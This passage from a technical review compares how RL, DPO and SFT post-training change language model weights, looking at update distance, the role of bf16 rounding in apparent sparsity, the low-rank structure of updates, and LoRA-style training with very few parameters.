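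| Method | Learning rate | Early distance | Final distance | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.0000005 | 0.024% | 0.13% | 5.4× |
| SFT | 0.000005 | 0.14% | 0.60% | 4.3× |
| SFT | 0.00005 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 3.1× |
| DPO | 0.0000005 | 0.009% | 0.032% | 3.4× |
| DPO | 0.000005 | 0.091% | 0.29% | 3.2× |
| DPO | 0.00005 | 0.91% | 3.0% | 3.3× |
| GRPO | 0.000001 | 0.013% | 0.034% | 2.6× |
| GRPO | 0.000003 | 0.040% | 0.095% | 2.4× |
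| GRPO | 0.00001 | 0.13% | 0.23% | 1.8× |

The early and final measurements are from steps 50 and 600 for SFT and DPO, and from steps 25 and 150 for GRPO. At equal learning rates, SFT moved the weights 1.2 to 4 times as far as DPO. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold multiplied the distance by 28 for SFT and 94 for DPO. Most of the gap between released SFT and RL updates therefore probably comes from how developers set up the training, not from the objective. The GRPO runs are consistent with this, since GRPO at its highest learning rate moved the weights by 0.23% in 150 steps, while SFT at its lowest rate moved them by 0.13% in 600 steps.

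Steps with random signs would multiply the distance by 3.5 for SFT and DPO and by 2.4 for GRPO, and steps that always had the same sign would multiply it by 12 and 6, respectively. In the growth column, the DPO runs and two of the GRPO runs are close to the random-sign prediction, while the distance grew faster for SFT at the lower learning rates. In longer runs at a learning rate of 0.000005, the distance kept growing, from 0.60% at step 600 to 1.7% at step 10,000 for SFT, and from 0.29% to 1.1% for DPO.

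Although the distance grows much like a random walk, the direction is far from random. The GRPO updates had a leverage of about 200–320 throughout training, so they changed the outputs far more than random updates of the same length would. A plausible reading is that each update contains a small consistent component, which causes most of the change in outputs, and a good deal of noise, so the norm largely measures the noise.

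The final distance is nonetheless repeatable when the recipe stays the same. Shiromani reran the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B twice from its released SFT checkpoint, with the training data in a different order each time. Both runs ended within 1% of the released model's distance.

### Distance and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether weight distance could replace KL divergence in their forgetting law. They returned to their small network, which loses accuracy on clothing as it trains on digits, and trained it with five methods: GRPO with and without a KL penalty, and SFT on three different sets of labels. Fifteen learning rates, along with checkpoints saved during training, gave about 500 results per method. They then fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting for each candidate measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

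| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (largest singular value) | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activations, L2 norm | 0.55 |
| Weight change, L1 norm (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |

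Some networks moved a long way and forgot little, while others forgot a lot after a short move, as one would expect if direction matters more than distance. An analysis of individual training steps supports this explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues compared each step's weight change with the direction that most increases the error on clothing. Steps that produced larger KL shifts tended to point more in that direction.

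The weak result for the Fisher-weighted measure is surprising. The measure uses F averaged over clothing pictures, so by the approximation above, it should track KL divergence on the task the network was forgetting. One possible reason is that some runs moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold, since learning rates went up to 0.001.

Another possibility is a common shortcut in computing F. Even this small network has about 536,000 weights, so the full matrix would have nearly 290 billion entries. Researchers often keep only the diagonal, which ignores how changes to different weights reinforce or cancel each other. In the two-weight example, the diagonal gives the same estimate for raising both weights as for raising one and lowering the other, although the true values are 0.005 nats and zero. These interactions can be very large in language models. When Shiromani randomly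 flipped the signs of the entries in three RLVR updates, which leaves the diagonal estimate unchanged, the true curvature fell by a factor of 264 to 533.

The comparison of predictors comes from a toy network. Its R² values pool SFT and RL runs over a wide range of learning rates, so they don't rule out a closer link within a single training recipe. KL divergence was a weaker predictor in the language models.

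In their language model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.00001–0.00009 for SFT and 0.00001–0.00005 for RL. These ranges largely overlapped, yet the SFT models still moved further in KL and forgot more. Small learning rates may explain why most released RL models are close to their starting weights, but they don't explain why the RL models forgot less in these experiments.

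### What weight distance is good for

The norm of a weight update isn't enough to tell whether a model has kept its abilities or its safety training. An update of 0.1% may barely affect the outputs or change them substantially, depending on its direction. Even a large update may do little damage, since part of the movement may lie along flat directions. Checking retention requires running the model, either to measure KL divergence on prompts that exercise the old abilities or to test those abilities directly. Weight distance is still attractive as a safety check because it can be computed without test prompts or running the model. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), for example, includes the total norm of an update among its baselines for detecting harmful fine-tuning.

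Distance is more useful for comparing checkpoints from one training run, where the data and method stay fixed. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports such a comparison for Smaug-Nemotron-3.5, a fine-tuned language model. The relative change in the weights grew from 0.0022% at step 75 to 0.0031% at step 100, and the number of command-line tasks solved rose from 46 to 52.5 out of 67. Later checkpoints had moved further and solved fewer tasks. The developers then used distance alone to choose a checkpoint for a second, 4-bit version of the model. The evidence for targeting this range of distances is weak, because the score at step 100 is an average of four runs and the other scores come from one run each.

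A cutoff that works across different models and recipes is harder to find. Shiromani preregistered a prediction that updates below 1% of the weights' norm would keep at least half of their benchmark gain when stretched to 1.5 times their length, and that larger updates would lose more than half. Most of the updates hadn't improved the benchmark scores enough to test this. The prediction was right for all three usable updates on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but for only one of five on the harder MATH-500. Several of the updates it got wrong were large ones that kept most of their gain.

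## How many weights change, and how much of the sparsity is rounding

After RL, most of a model's stored weights often have exactly the same values as before. The evidence now favours rounding as the explanation, rather than RL training only a small part of the network. RL seems to move nearly every weight, but most of the movements are too small to change the value stored in bf16, the usual 16-bit number format. The number of unchanged weights depends on the size and consistency of the training steps.

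### The share of weights that stay the same

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten released models with their starting checkpoints. The models came from seven training methods, including GRPO, DPO and PPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of each model's weights were unchanged, to within a tolerance of 0.00001. SFT stages left only 6–15% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through about 8,000 steps of RL directly from a pretrained model and still shared 86% of its weights with that model.

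Almost every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, and the updates had nearly full rank. Only the normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, hardly changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tracked a training run with PRIME, an on-policy method that rewards intermediate steps as well as final answers. The share of unchanged weights fell at first, then levelled off near 80%.

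### How bf16 rounds small changes away

A bf16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its power of two and seven for its position between that power and the next. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values, so neighbouring values between 0.015625 and 0.03125 are about 0.000122 apart. The closest bf16 value to 0.02 is 0.0200195, and the next one up is 0.0201416. If a weight stored as 0.0200195 changes by less than half that gap, about 0.000061, it rounds back to its original value.

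Adam's steps in RL are much smaller than this, usually close to a learning rate of about 0.000003. If the software applies steps of that size directly to a bf16 weight near 0.02, each one is rounded away, and the weight never moves however long training lasts.

Most training software avoids this by keeping a second copy of the weights, called master weights, in the more precise float32 format. The optimizer adds each step to the master copy, and the software rounds that copy to bf16 whenever it runs the model. Twenty upward steps of 0.000003 leave the bf16 value at 0.0200195, but the 21st moves it to 0.0201416. Upward and downward steps that cancel out leave the bf16 value unchanged.

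Permanently losing the steps can affect training. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that direct bf16 training needs a higher learning rate than training with float32 master weights, to compensate for the steps that rounding removes. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) describes the same problem in models that control robots.

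The gap between neighbouring values also grows with the size of the weight, from about 0.000008 near 0.001 to about 0.001 near 0.2. The same step can therefore change the stored value of a small weight but not that of a large one.

### Stricter counts

The tolerance of 0.00001 overstates sparsity. For weights below about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues repeat the count in an appendix with a tolerance a thousand times smaller. KTO, SimPO and ORPO are relatives of DPO that also learn from preference data:

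| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Mistral 7B Base | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral ORPO alpha | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |

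The highest figure in the headline range falls from 96% to 72%. The last model in the table is below that range even with the looser tolerance. The range doesn't cover this model because the paper's main comparison leaves it out.

Zhu and colleagues use a relative tolerance instead, counting a weight as unchanged if its two values differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one. Two different bf16 values always differ by more than 0.39%, so in practice the test checks whether the stored values are identical. When both checkpoints are already in bf16, a fixed tolerance can only exaggerate sparsity. Zhu and colleagues object that it can also report changes where there are none, as with 1024.001 and 1024.002, which both round to 1024 in bf16, but bf16 checkpoints can't contain such values.

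By the relative test, RL left 36–92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6–18.8%. The most direct comparison is between two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, where SFT left 18.8% of weights unchanged and GRPO left 68.3%. Longer training seems to reduce the unchanged share. Of two RL models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DeepScaleR left 53.8% of weights unchanged, while ProRL, which was trained for more than 3,000 steps, left 38.4%.

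The gap between RL and SFT therefore still appears under a better test, but Mukherjee and colleagues' estimate that RL changes "5%–30% of the parameters" is too low for many models.

### Evidence that nearly every weight moves

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the role of rounding by repeating their training in float32. The models performed just as well, but their updates showed no sparsity. Zhu and colleagues instead raised the learning rate, which made more of the steps large enough to change the bf16 weights, and most of the sparsity disappeared.

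Miahi and Belilovsky measured both gradients and weights while using GRPO on maths problems to train five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5–7 billion weights, at a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value. Even at the steps that changed the most weights, more than 98% stayed the same. Adding float32 master weights made little difference, and more than 99.4% of the bf16 values in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights still stayed the same at each step.

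These results conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' claim that about 70% of the weights in the PRIME run remained "untouched" throughout training. They inferred this from saved bf16 checkpoints, which can't record changes too small for the format to represent.

Miahi and Belilovsky's explanation depends on the sizes of the weights. The median weight magnitude in their models is about 0.012. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical Adam step can change a weight's stored value only if its magnitude is below about 0.0008, and roughly 96% of weights are larger.

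Their 99% is for a single step, so it can't be compared with the whole-run figures above. After eight steps, more than 98% of the weights still had the same stored value. If a different 1% changed at each step, only about 92% would be unchanged after eight. Many of the changes must therefore be to the same weights, which either move repeatedly or switch back and forth between neighbouring values.

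RL systems often generate answers on separate machines, which need updated weights as training proceeds. Miahi and Belilovsky's method, PULSE, takes advantage of the sparsity by sending only the bf16 values that changed. For a model with 7 billion weights, this reduced the average transfer from 14 GB to 108 MB, and the receiving machines reconstructed the weights exactly.

### How much rounding can explain

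A simple calculation shows how much sparsity to expect from rounding. Zhu and colleagues trained one model for 300 steps with four weight updates each, at a learning rate of 0.000001. Suppose that each of these 1,200 updates moves every weight up or down at random by exactly the learning rate. The net movement is then typically √1,200 × 0.000001, or about 0.000035. Suppose also that the weights follow a bell curve with a median magnitude of 0.012. The share of stored values that change is then:

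| Magnitude of the weight | Share of all weights | Movement needed to change the stored value | Changed at learning rate 0.000001 | Changed at learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.031 | 8% | 0.00012 or more | Under 0.1% | 72% |
| 0.016–0.031 | 30% | 0.000061 | 8% | 86% |
| 0.008–0.016 | 28% | 0.000031 | 38% | 93% |
| 0.004–0.008 | 17% | 0.000015 | 66% | 96% |
| Below 0.004 | 17% | 0.000008 or less | 88% | 99% |

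In total, 61% of the weights keep their stored values at the lower learning rate and 9% at the higher one. These figures fall within the ranges that Zhu and colleagues measured for RL and SFT, although the calculation involves no reward, KL penalty or training data. A tenfold difference in learning rate could therefore account for most of the gap in sparsity between RL and SFT.

The random signs matter as much as the learning rate. If all 1,200 steps had the same sign, a weight would move by 0.0012, enough to change almost every stored value even at the lower rate.

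RL steps seem to cancel out more than SFT steps. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each new gradient with a running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.997 in an SFT run and −0.007 in an RL run. The SFT figure can't hold throughout every run, because perfectly aligned steps would make the distance from the start grow in proportion to the number of steps, and in Shiromani's SFT runs it grew much more slowly. Still, the contrast suggests that SFT would change more stored weights than RL even at the same learning rate.

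### The KL penalty and the source of the data

The KL penalty has almost no effect on sparsity. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Three of the methods in their main comparison, ORPO, SimPO and PRIME, have no KL penalty but still produced sparse updates. They report that gradient clipping, which limits the overall size of the gradient, also made little difference.

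This is expected with Adam, because its steps stay about the same size even when the penalty changes the gradient. A KL penalty can therefore keep the policy close to its starting point without leaving more of the stored weights unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues give more importance to the source of the data. In their account, updates are sparse when the training answers are "in-distribution", meaning that the current model was already fairly likely to produce them. They support this with cases that separate the data from the training method:

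| Training | Are the answers in-distribution? | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes | 91.2% |
| The same, with new answers sampled as training proceeds | Yes | 69.4% |
| DPO after SFT on similar data, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 81.4% |
| Ordinary SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | No | 6.8% |
| DPO on out-of-distribution answers, Llama 3.1 8B | No | 6.8% |
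| DPO on out-of-distribution answers, Zephyr 7B | No | 7.7% |

It is less clear what causes this pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs to change little to learn from answers to which it already assigns high probability. Smaller gradients alone would not make the updates sparser, because Adam would rescale them. In-distribution data could still increase sparsity if it made the steps cancel each other out more. The comparison also mixes released models with new training runs, so the learning rate and training length may differ along with the data.

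The 7.7% figure for Zephyr is also hard to reconcile with the measured size of the update. If 92% of the stored bf16 values had changed, each of those would have moved by at least 0.39% of its value. For weights that follow a bell curve, the whole update would then be at least 0.3% of the weights' norm, but Shiromani measured only 0.14% for Zephyr's DPO stage. The 7.7% may come from a different run, or from a comparison with a checkpoint from before SFT, which would include SFT's changes as well.

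Miahi and Belilovsky tested a milder version of the idea by training on answers from older copies of the model. Even with new answers generated only once every 32 steps, more than 98.5% of the stored weights stayed the same at each step. Slightly outdated answers therefore don't undo the sparsity, though they are much closer to the model's own distribution than SFT data from an outside source.

### Do different runs change the same weights?

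If RL trained a special part of the network, different runs from the same checkpoint should change many of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found this overlap when they compared pairs of runs that differed in random seed, in data, or in seed, data and algorithm together. The overlap was well above their estimate of chance, which assumes every weight is equally likely to change.

But small weights are more likely to change than large ones in every run, which creates overlap by itself. The last column of the table below extends the earlier calculation to two runs whose weights move at random and independently of each other. It applies the same tolerance as Mukherjee and colleagues, and sets the typical movement in each run to match the share of weights that changed:

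| Difference between the runs | Changed weights in one run that also changed in the other | Chance, if all weights are alike | Expected from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 61% | 37% | 59% |
| Data: share of the Tülu run's changes | 27% | 15% | 28% |
| Data: share of the changes in the run on PRIME data | 67% | 37% | 72% |
| Seed, data and algorithm: share of the DPO run's changes | 59% | 23% | 58% |
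| Seed, data and algorithm: share of the PRIME run's changes | 33% | 13% | 32% |

The expected overlap is within five percentage points of the measured overlap in every case. The calculation is crude, since real weight distributions vary from layer to layer, and some of the agreement may be luck. But it shows that overlap of this size doesn't require a shared subnetwork that RL tends to update. Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence of a real bias toward certain weights. They found that the changes from different runs line up in particular rows and columns of a matrix.

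### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the changed weights is enough. They trained a model normally and noted which weights changed. They then repeated the training from the same starting checkpoint, with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for all the weights that had not changed.

The retrained models did at least as well as the originals. With DPO, the average score on five reasoning benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 41.9. With PRIME, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 69.8% to 72.2%. That gain is 12 problems out of 500, close to what chance could produce.

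The weights also ended up close to those of the original trained model. With a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of them matched in the DPO experiment and 90.5% in the PRIME experiment. With a tolerance of 0.0001, 100% matched in both. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as support for their conjecture that training the subnetwork alone produces nearly the same model as full training.

These matches are less impressive than they look because the frozen weights match automatically. The experiment froze only weights that had not changed in the first run. If the first PRIME run left 77% of the weights unchanged, as the released PRIME model did, only 23% could differ, and the 9.5% that did would be about two-fifths of the weights the second run trained.

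A match within the looser tolerance of 0.0001 is even weaker evidence. Shiromani found that DPO moved the Tülu 3 8B weights by 0.084% of their norm, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.000015 for weights of typical size. At most about 2% of the weights can then have moved by more than 0.0001, so even the starting checkpoint would match the trained model on at least about 98% of its weights.

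Rounding also makes the good benchmark scores less surprising. In bf16, a movement below the threshold has no effect on the model's answers. If training applies its steps directly to bf16 weights, freezing a weight that would never have moved changes nothing. With float32 master weights, freezing discards small movements that had not reached the bf16 model by the end of the first run. Some of the frozen weights may have changed during that run and then returned to their starting values, but the experiment suggests that the model doesn't need those changes.

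The trained weights also don't have to be the ones that changed in an earlier run. Zhu and colleagues chose which weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model to train before doing any RL. After 320 steps, training all the weights averaged 57.4% on four maths benchmarks. Training only a low-magnitude group, about 59% of the weights, averaged 56.7%, and training a random 74% averaged 55.3%. These groups are much larger than the subnetworks of Mukherjee and colleagues, so the experiments aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that RL can reach similar performance through many different sets of weights.

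### Even fewer changes with plain SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest common optimizer. It multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam adds two features: momentum, which averages recent gradients, and a separate rescaling for each weight. *Do We Need Adam?* tested both features by training Qwen3-8B on maths with four optimizers. AdamW is the common variant of Adam, and the scores are averages over six benchmarks:

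| Optimizer | Momentum | Rescaling for each weight | Unchanged weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 69.5 |
| RMSProp | No | Yes | 86.5% | 71.1 |
| SGD with momentum | Yes | No | 99.99% | 67.3 |
| SGD | No | No | 99.99% | 70.0 |

SGD matched AdamW while changing about 0.01% of the weights, or roughly 800,000 out of 8 billion. The abstract of *Do We Need Adam?*, which also appears in the paper's ICML 2026 listing, gives the share as "fewer than 0.02%". That is the best case, and the range across the paper's models, tasks and algorithms is 0.02–0.46%.

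The table shows that rescaling accounts for most of the difference in sparsity. Without rescaling, the size of each step depends on the size of the gradient. The experiments used a much higher learning rate for SGD, but most weights apparently still moved too little to change their stored values. Miahi and Belilovsky had predicted that SGD might give equal or greater sparsity when gradient clipping keeps the gradients small, but they didn't test this.

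This result makes it hard to treat any particular level of sparsity as a property of RL, because the share of changed weights varied more than a thousandfold while the task and algorithm stayed the same.

It also gives the best reason not to dismiss sparsity as a rounding artefact. If the benchmarks ran on bf16 weights, as is usual, the SGD model achieved its full improvement with 99.99% of its weights unchanged by training, and any smaller changes in a float32 copy did not affect its answers. Most of the visible changes that AdamW makes are therefore unnecessary for good performance.

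### Whether rounding is the cause

Zhu and colleagues describe bf16 as amplifying sparsity rather than causing it. Their training software keeps the optimizer's running averages in float32, so they conclude that limited precision can't be the whole explanation. In their view, RL is consistently biased toward making larger changes to certain weights, and rounding makes this bias visible by removing the smaller changes elsewhere.

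The point about float32 is weaker than it sounds, because the software still rounds the weights to bf16 to run the model, however precisely the optimizer tracks them. Miahi and Belilovsky found high sparsity even with float32 master weights. Shenfeld and colleagues showed that the sparsity disappears without the rounding, so in that sense rounding is the cause.

But rounding doesn't explain why so many weights are still below the threshold after hundreds or thousands of steps. With float32 master weights, even small updates would eventually cross it if they always went in the same direction. The steps must be small and largely cancel out, and both depend on how the training works. RL may also favour certain weights for reasons other than their size. Comparing the float32 master weights before and after training would test this directly, because it would reveal changes that are lost in bf16.

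Mukherjee and colleagues are cautious on some of these points in the later version of their paper. The abstract describes the remaining weights as "effectively unchanged" and presents the role of in-distribution data as a conjecture. It still describes the sparsity as "intrinsic", which is hard to reconcile with the float32 result.

### Rounding and interpolation

Rounding can also affect blends of two models. Suppose RL moved a weight by one bf16 gap, from 0.0200195 to 0.0201416. Keeping 30% of the update gives 0.0200561, which rounds back to the starting value. Keeping 70% gives 0.0201050, which rounds to the final value. A blend stored in bf16 therefore keeps all of a one-gap change or none of it, and every such weight switches at about η = 0.5.

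Weights that moved by several gaps can take intermediate values, so they change in smaller stages. Storing the blend in float32 avoids the problem, because each weight can then take almost exactly the value the interpolation formula gives. A sparse update does not by itself make interpolation smooth, and if the sparsity comes from bf16 rounding, the same rounding can make the path between the two models more abrupt.

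## Whether the updates are low-rank

A "low-rank update" can mean that the update has few nonzero singular values, that a few directions account for most of its energy, or that training a low-rank update instead would work as well. RL training of all the weights produces nearly full-rank updates, and the leading direction of each matrix's update seems to account for only a few percent of its energy. Yet low-rank training often matches full training, at least on maths problems.

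### Rank and energy

A matrix's energy is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. A singular direction's share of the energy is its squared singular value divided by that sum.

A 4 × 4 matrix with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has full rank, 4, because none of them is zero. But the first direction alone closely approximates the matrix, since it carries 100/103, or 97%, of the energy (the sum of the squared singular values). The effective rank, which depends on how evenly the singular values are spread, is 2.2.

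The same kind of spike carries a much smaller share of the energy in a matrix of realistic size. If a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has one singular value of 10 and 4,095 values of 1, the largest carries only 100/4,195 of the energy, or 2.4%, and the effective rank is 4,082. The largest singular value would have to be about 64 times as large as the others to carry half the energy.

Some papers instead report a direction's share of the norm (15% in this example), which is the square root of its energy share and therefore larger.

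### Exact rank is nearly full

Mukherjee and colleagues computed the rank of every update matrix in four models and averaged the results for each model. The averages ranged from 99.2% of the maximum possible rank for a Llama 3 8B model trained with KTO to 99.8% for Tülu 3 8B after DPO. DeepSeekMath 7B, trained with GRPO, averaged 99.4%. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates for every algorithm they tried, including SFT, so exact rank doesn't distinguish RL from SFT.

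For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix has rank one, because it is the product of two vectors, one from the layer's input and one from the error at its output. But a batch contains many thousands of tokens, and adding 4,096 unrelated rank-one matrices can produce a matrix of rank 4,096. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, cite the rank-one form as support for the idea that one direction dominates RL updates. SFT gradients also have this form, so it can't explain a difference between RL and SFT.

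Rounding raises the exact rank further. Suppose training adds 0.00005 to all four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, which is a rank-one update. The diagonal weights are near 0.02 and the other two are near 0.005. In bf16, the diagonal weights round back to their old values, while the smaller weights each move by about 0.00006. The stored update has zeros on the diagonal and equal entries elsewhere, so it has rank two, with two equal singular values. Even a LoRA update could therefore look nearly full-rank once merged into bf16 weights.

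### The leading directions carry a minority of the energy

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, measured how much of the norm of each matrix's update lies in its leading direction. They compared RL with DPO, SFT and two kinds of distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one. The energy shares in the table below are approximate because they are the squares of the reported norm shares. The last column gives the MATH-500 accuracy of a model that keeps only the leading directions, as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy.

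| Training | Average norm of the update | Leading direction's share of the norm | Approximate share of the energy | Relative accuracy with the leading direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 3.7% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 1.3% | 62% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 10.5% | 1.1% | 56% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Distillation on fixed answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

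The RL update is the most concentrated of the five, but its leading direction carries only about 4% of its energy. That is still far more than the roughly 0.1% expected in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers.

*Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports that in the RL update of a DeepSeek model, the top 10% of directions carried 52% of the energy, the top 50% carried 85%, and the top 70% carried 93%. In a large square random matrix, the top 10% would carry about 31%. The update is therefore somewhat compressible, but a close copy would need most of its directions.

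*GeoRA* and Ye and colleagues seem to disagree about whether the updates are low-rank. *GeoRA* finds that the update from full RL training has a "heavy-tailed", compressible spectrum, and takes this as support for low-rank training. Ye and colleagues also describe a heavy tail, but find almost all the energy in the tail.

The two papers use the term for opposite ends of the spectrum. In *GeoRA*, a heavy-tailed spectrum has a few singular values much larger than the rest. For Ye and colleagues, the tail is the long run of smaller values after the first. A spectrum can have both features, as in the example with one value of 10 and 4,095 values of 1. *GeoRA* plots the shape of the update's spectrum but gives no energy share, so the measurements don't conflict. Its statement that a few components hold most of the spectral mass refers to a masked copy of the pretrained weights, not to the RL update.

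The tail's role is less clear. Ye and colleagues argue that it can't be random noise because its singular values fall almost linearly, but the singular values of a square random matrix fall in much the same way. Rounding probably adds to the tail too, since the gaps between bf16 values are often several times the typical weight change from DPO or RLVR. A noisy tail would also fit the random-walk growth in the length of RL updates.

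### Keeping only the leading direction

Cai and colleagues' best-known result is that the leading direction of each update matrix alone recovers over 99% of the benefit of RL. They scaled this direction up until its norm matched that of the whole matrix, then added it to the starting weights. Across their RL models, this gave an average of 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy. Outside maths, a Qwen3-4B model trained by self-play on a simple form of poker won 65% of its games against a Gemini model, and its rank-one version won 62%.

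The scaling is large. A direction with 19.3% of the update's norm has to be multiplied by about five to match the norm of the whole update. Accuracy peaked at about 70% of the full norm, which is between three and four times the direction's trained strength. Ye and colleagues say that without scaling, the leading direction would be too weak to have an effect. So the result doesn't mean that the rest of the update can be deleted without scaling up what remains.

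The 99% figure is also a ratio of accuracies, so it includes accuracy the model had before RL. After 5% of its training, Qwen3-8B already had 77% of its final accuracy on MATH-500.

Cai and colleagues conclude that this rank-one property is distinctive of RL, because SFT and distillation did badly in the same test. The table suggests that the size of the update may explain the difference instead. Relative accuracy falls steadily as the update's norm rises, but it doesn't follow the energy share. For example, distillation on fixed answers has a more concentrated update than DPO, yet its rank-one version is almost useless.

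The SFT update was about a thousand times as long as the RL update, and scaling put all of that length into one direction per matrix. The resulting model had at most 2.5% accuracy, whereas *GeoRA* reports 71% for the same Qwen3-8B base model. The rank-one SFT update therefore left the model far less accurate than it was before training. A fair test would compare SFT and RL updates of equal length.

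Similar caution applies to the DPO result, because this DPO update was about 80 times as long as the RL update, whereas DPO and RLVR moved the weights by similar amounts in most of the released models Shiromani measured.

An update's direction matters as well as its strength. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds one model's RL update to another model. A rank-one version, which keeps only each matrix's leading direction and scales it up to the full update's norm, scored 81.0 on MathVista, a test of maths problems with images. Amplifying the whole update by the same factors gave 77.6. The rank-one score fell to 77.8 when the update was computed from a checkpoint earlier than the one where RL began.

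The leading direction also changes predictably during training. Cai and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 40% of a Qwen3-8B run to extrapolate its final rank-one update. The extrapolated model averaged 53.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 46.3 for the 40% checkpoint and 53.4 for the fully trained model.

Keeping only the leading direction hurts performance in areas that maths scores don't measure. Ye and colleagues applied the same procedure to four models trained only with RLVR. Each lost about 3 points on MMLU and about 4 on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Three of the four also lost 3 to 7 points on instruction following.

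Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded directions maintain these abilities. But the abilities largely come from earlier training, so the damage may instead come from amplifying the leading direction. Results for one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B-R1, suggest this. Its rank-one version scored 73.2 on SafetyBench, below both the full RL model (77.4) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (78.3), which was apparently its starting checkpoint. Testing the leading direction at its original strength would help separate the two explanations.

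### Training a low-rank update from the start

LoRA avoids the problem of choosing which directions to keep, because training finds a low-rank update directly. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at many learning rates. In policy gradient RL on maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B, even rank-one LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. In larger experiments with Qwen3-8B, the training curves were almost identical across ranks, and LoRA and full fine-tuning both produced models that backtracked and checked their own work.

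The report explains this by how little information RL provides. For each answer, the policy gradient is

(gradient of the answer's log-probability) × (advantage)

where the advantage is how much better the answer's reward was than average. The first factor depends on the model and the sampled answer, but not on whether the answer was good. All the information about the reward therefore comes from the advantage. If that number can take B different values, one answer supplies at most log₂ B bits, or about one bit when answers are simply right or wrong.

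The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, and it provided at most one bit per answer, or about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-one LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trainable weights. Earlier research suggests that networks can store about two bits per weight, so this LoRA could hold about 6 million bits. SFT provides far more information than RL, up to roughly one bit per token, and low-rank LoRA fell behind full training on large SFT datasets.

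This argument shows that a rank-one update has enough capacity, but not that training can find a good one. The adapter's placement also matters. In RL on MATH, LoRA on the attention layers alone did worse than LoRA on the MLP layers, the other main component of a transformer. Yet even a rank-one attention adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about a million weights, more than enough by this count. The argument also doesn't determine the rank of a full update, because full training can spread the same 320,000 bits over every direction in a matrix.

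### How few trained weights are enough

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) restricts the updates much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, changes each pretrained matrix only among its two leading singular directions, so the update has rank at most two. Each update is a weighted sum of fixed random patterns, and only the few coefficients in that sum are trained. Many matrices can share the same coefficients, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

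Morris and colleagues used GRPO to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Training the same 13 parameters with SFT reached 83%. Part of the gain may come from formatting, since the starting model scores 88% on GSM8K in the paper's other evaluation. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs and learn only a different style, such as writing longer answers.

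Their experiments on harder problems are more informative. These are average scores on six maths benchmarks:

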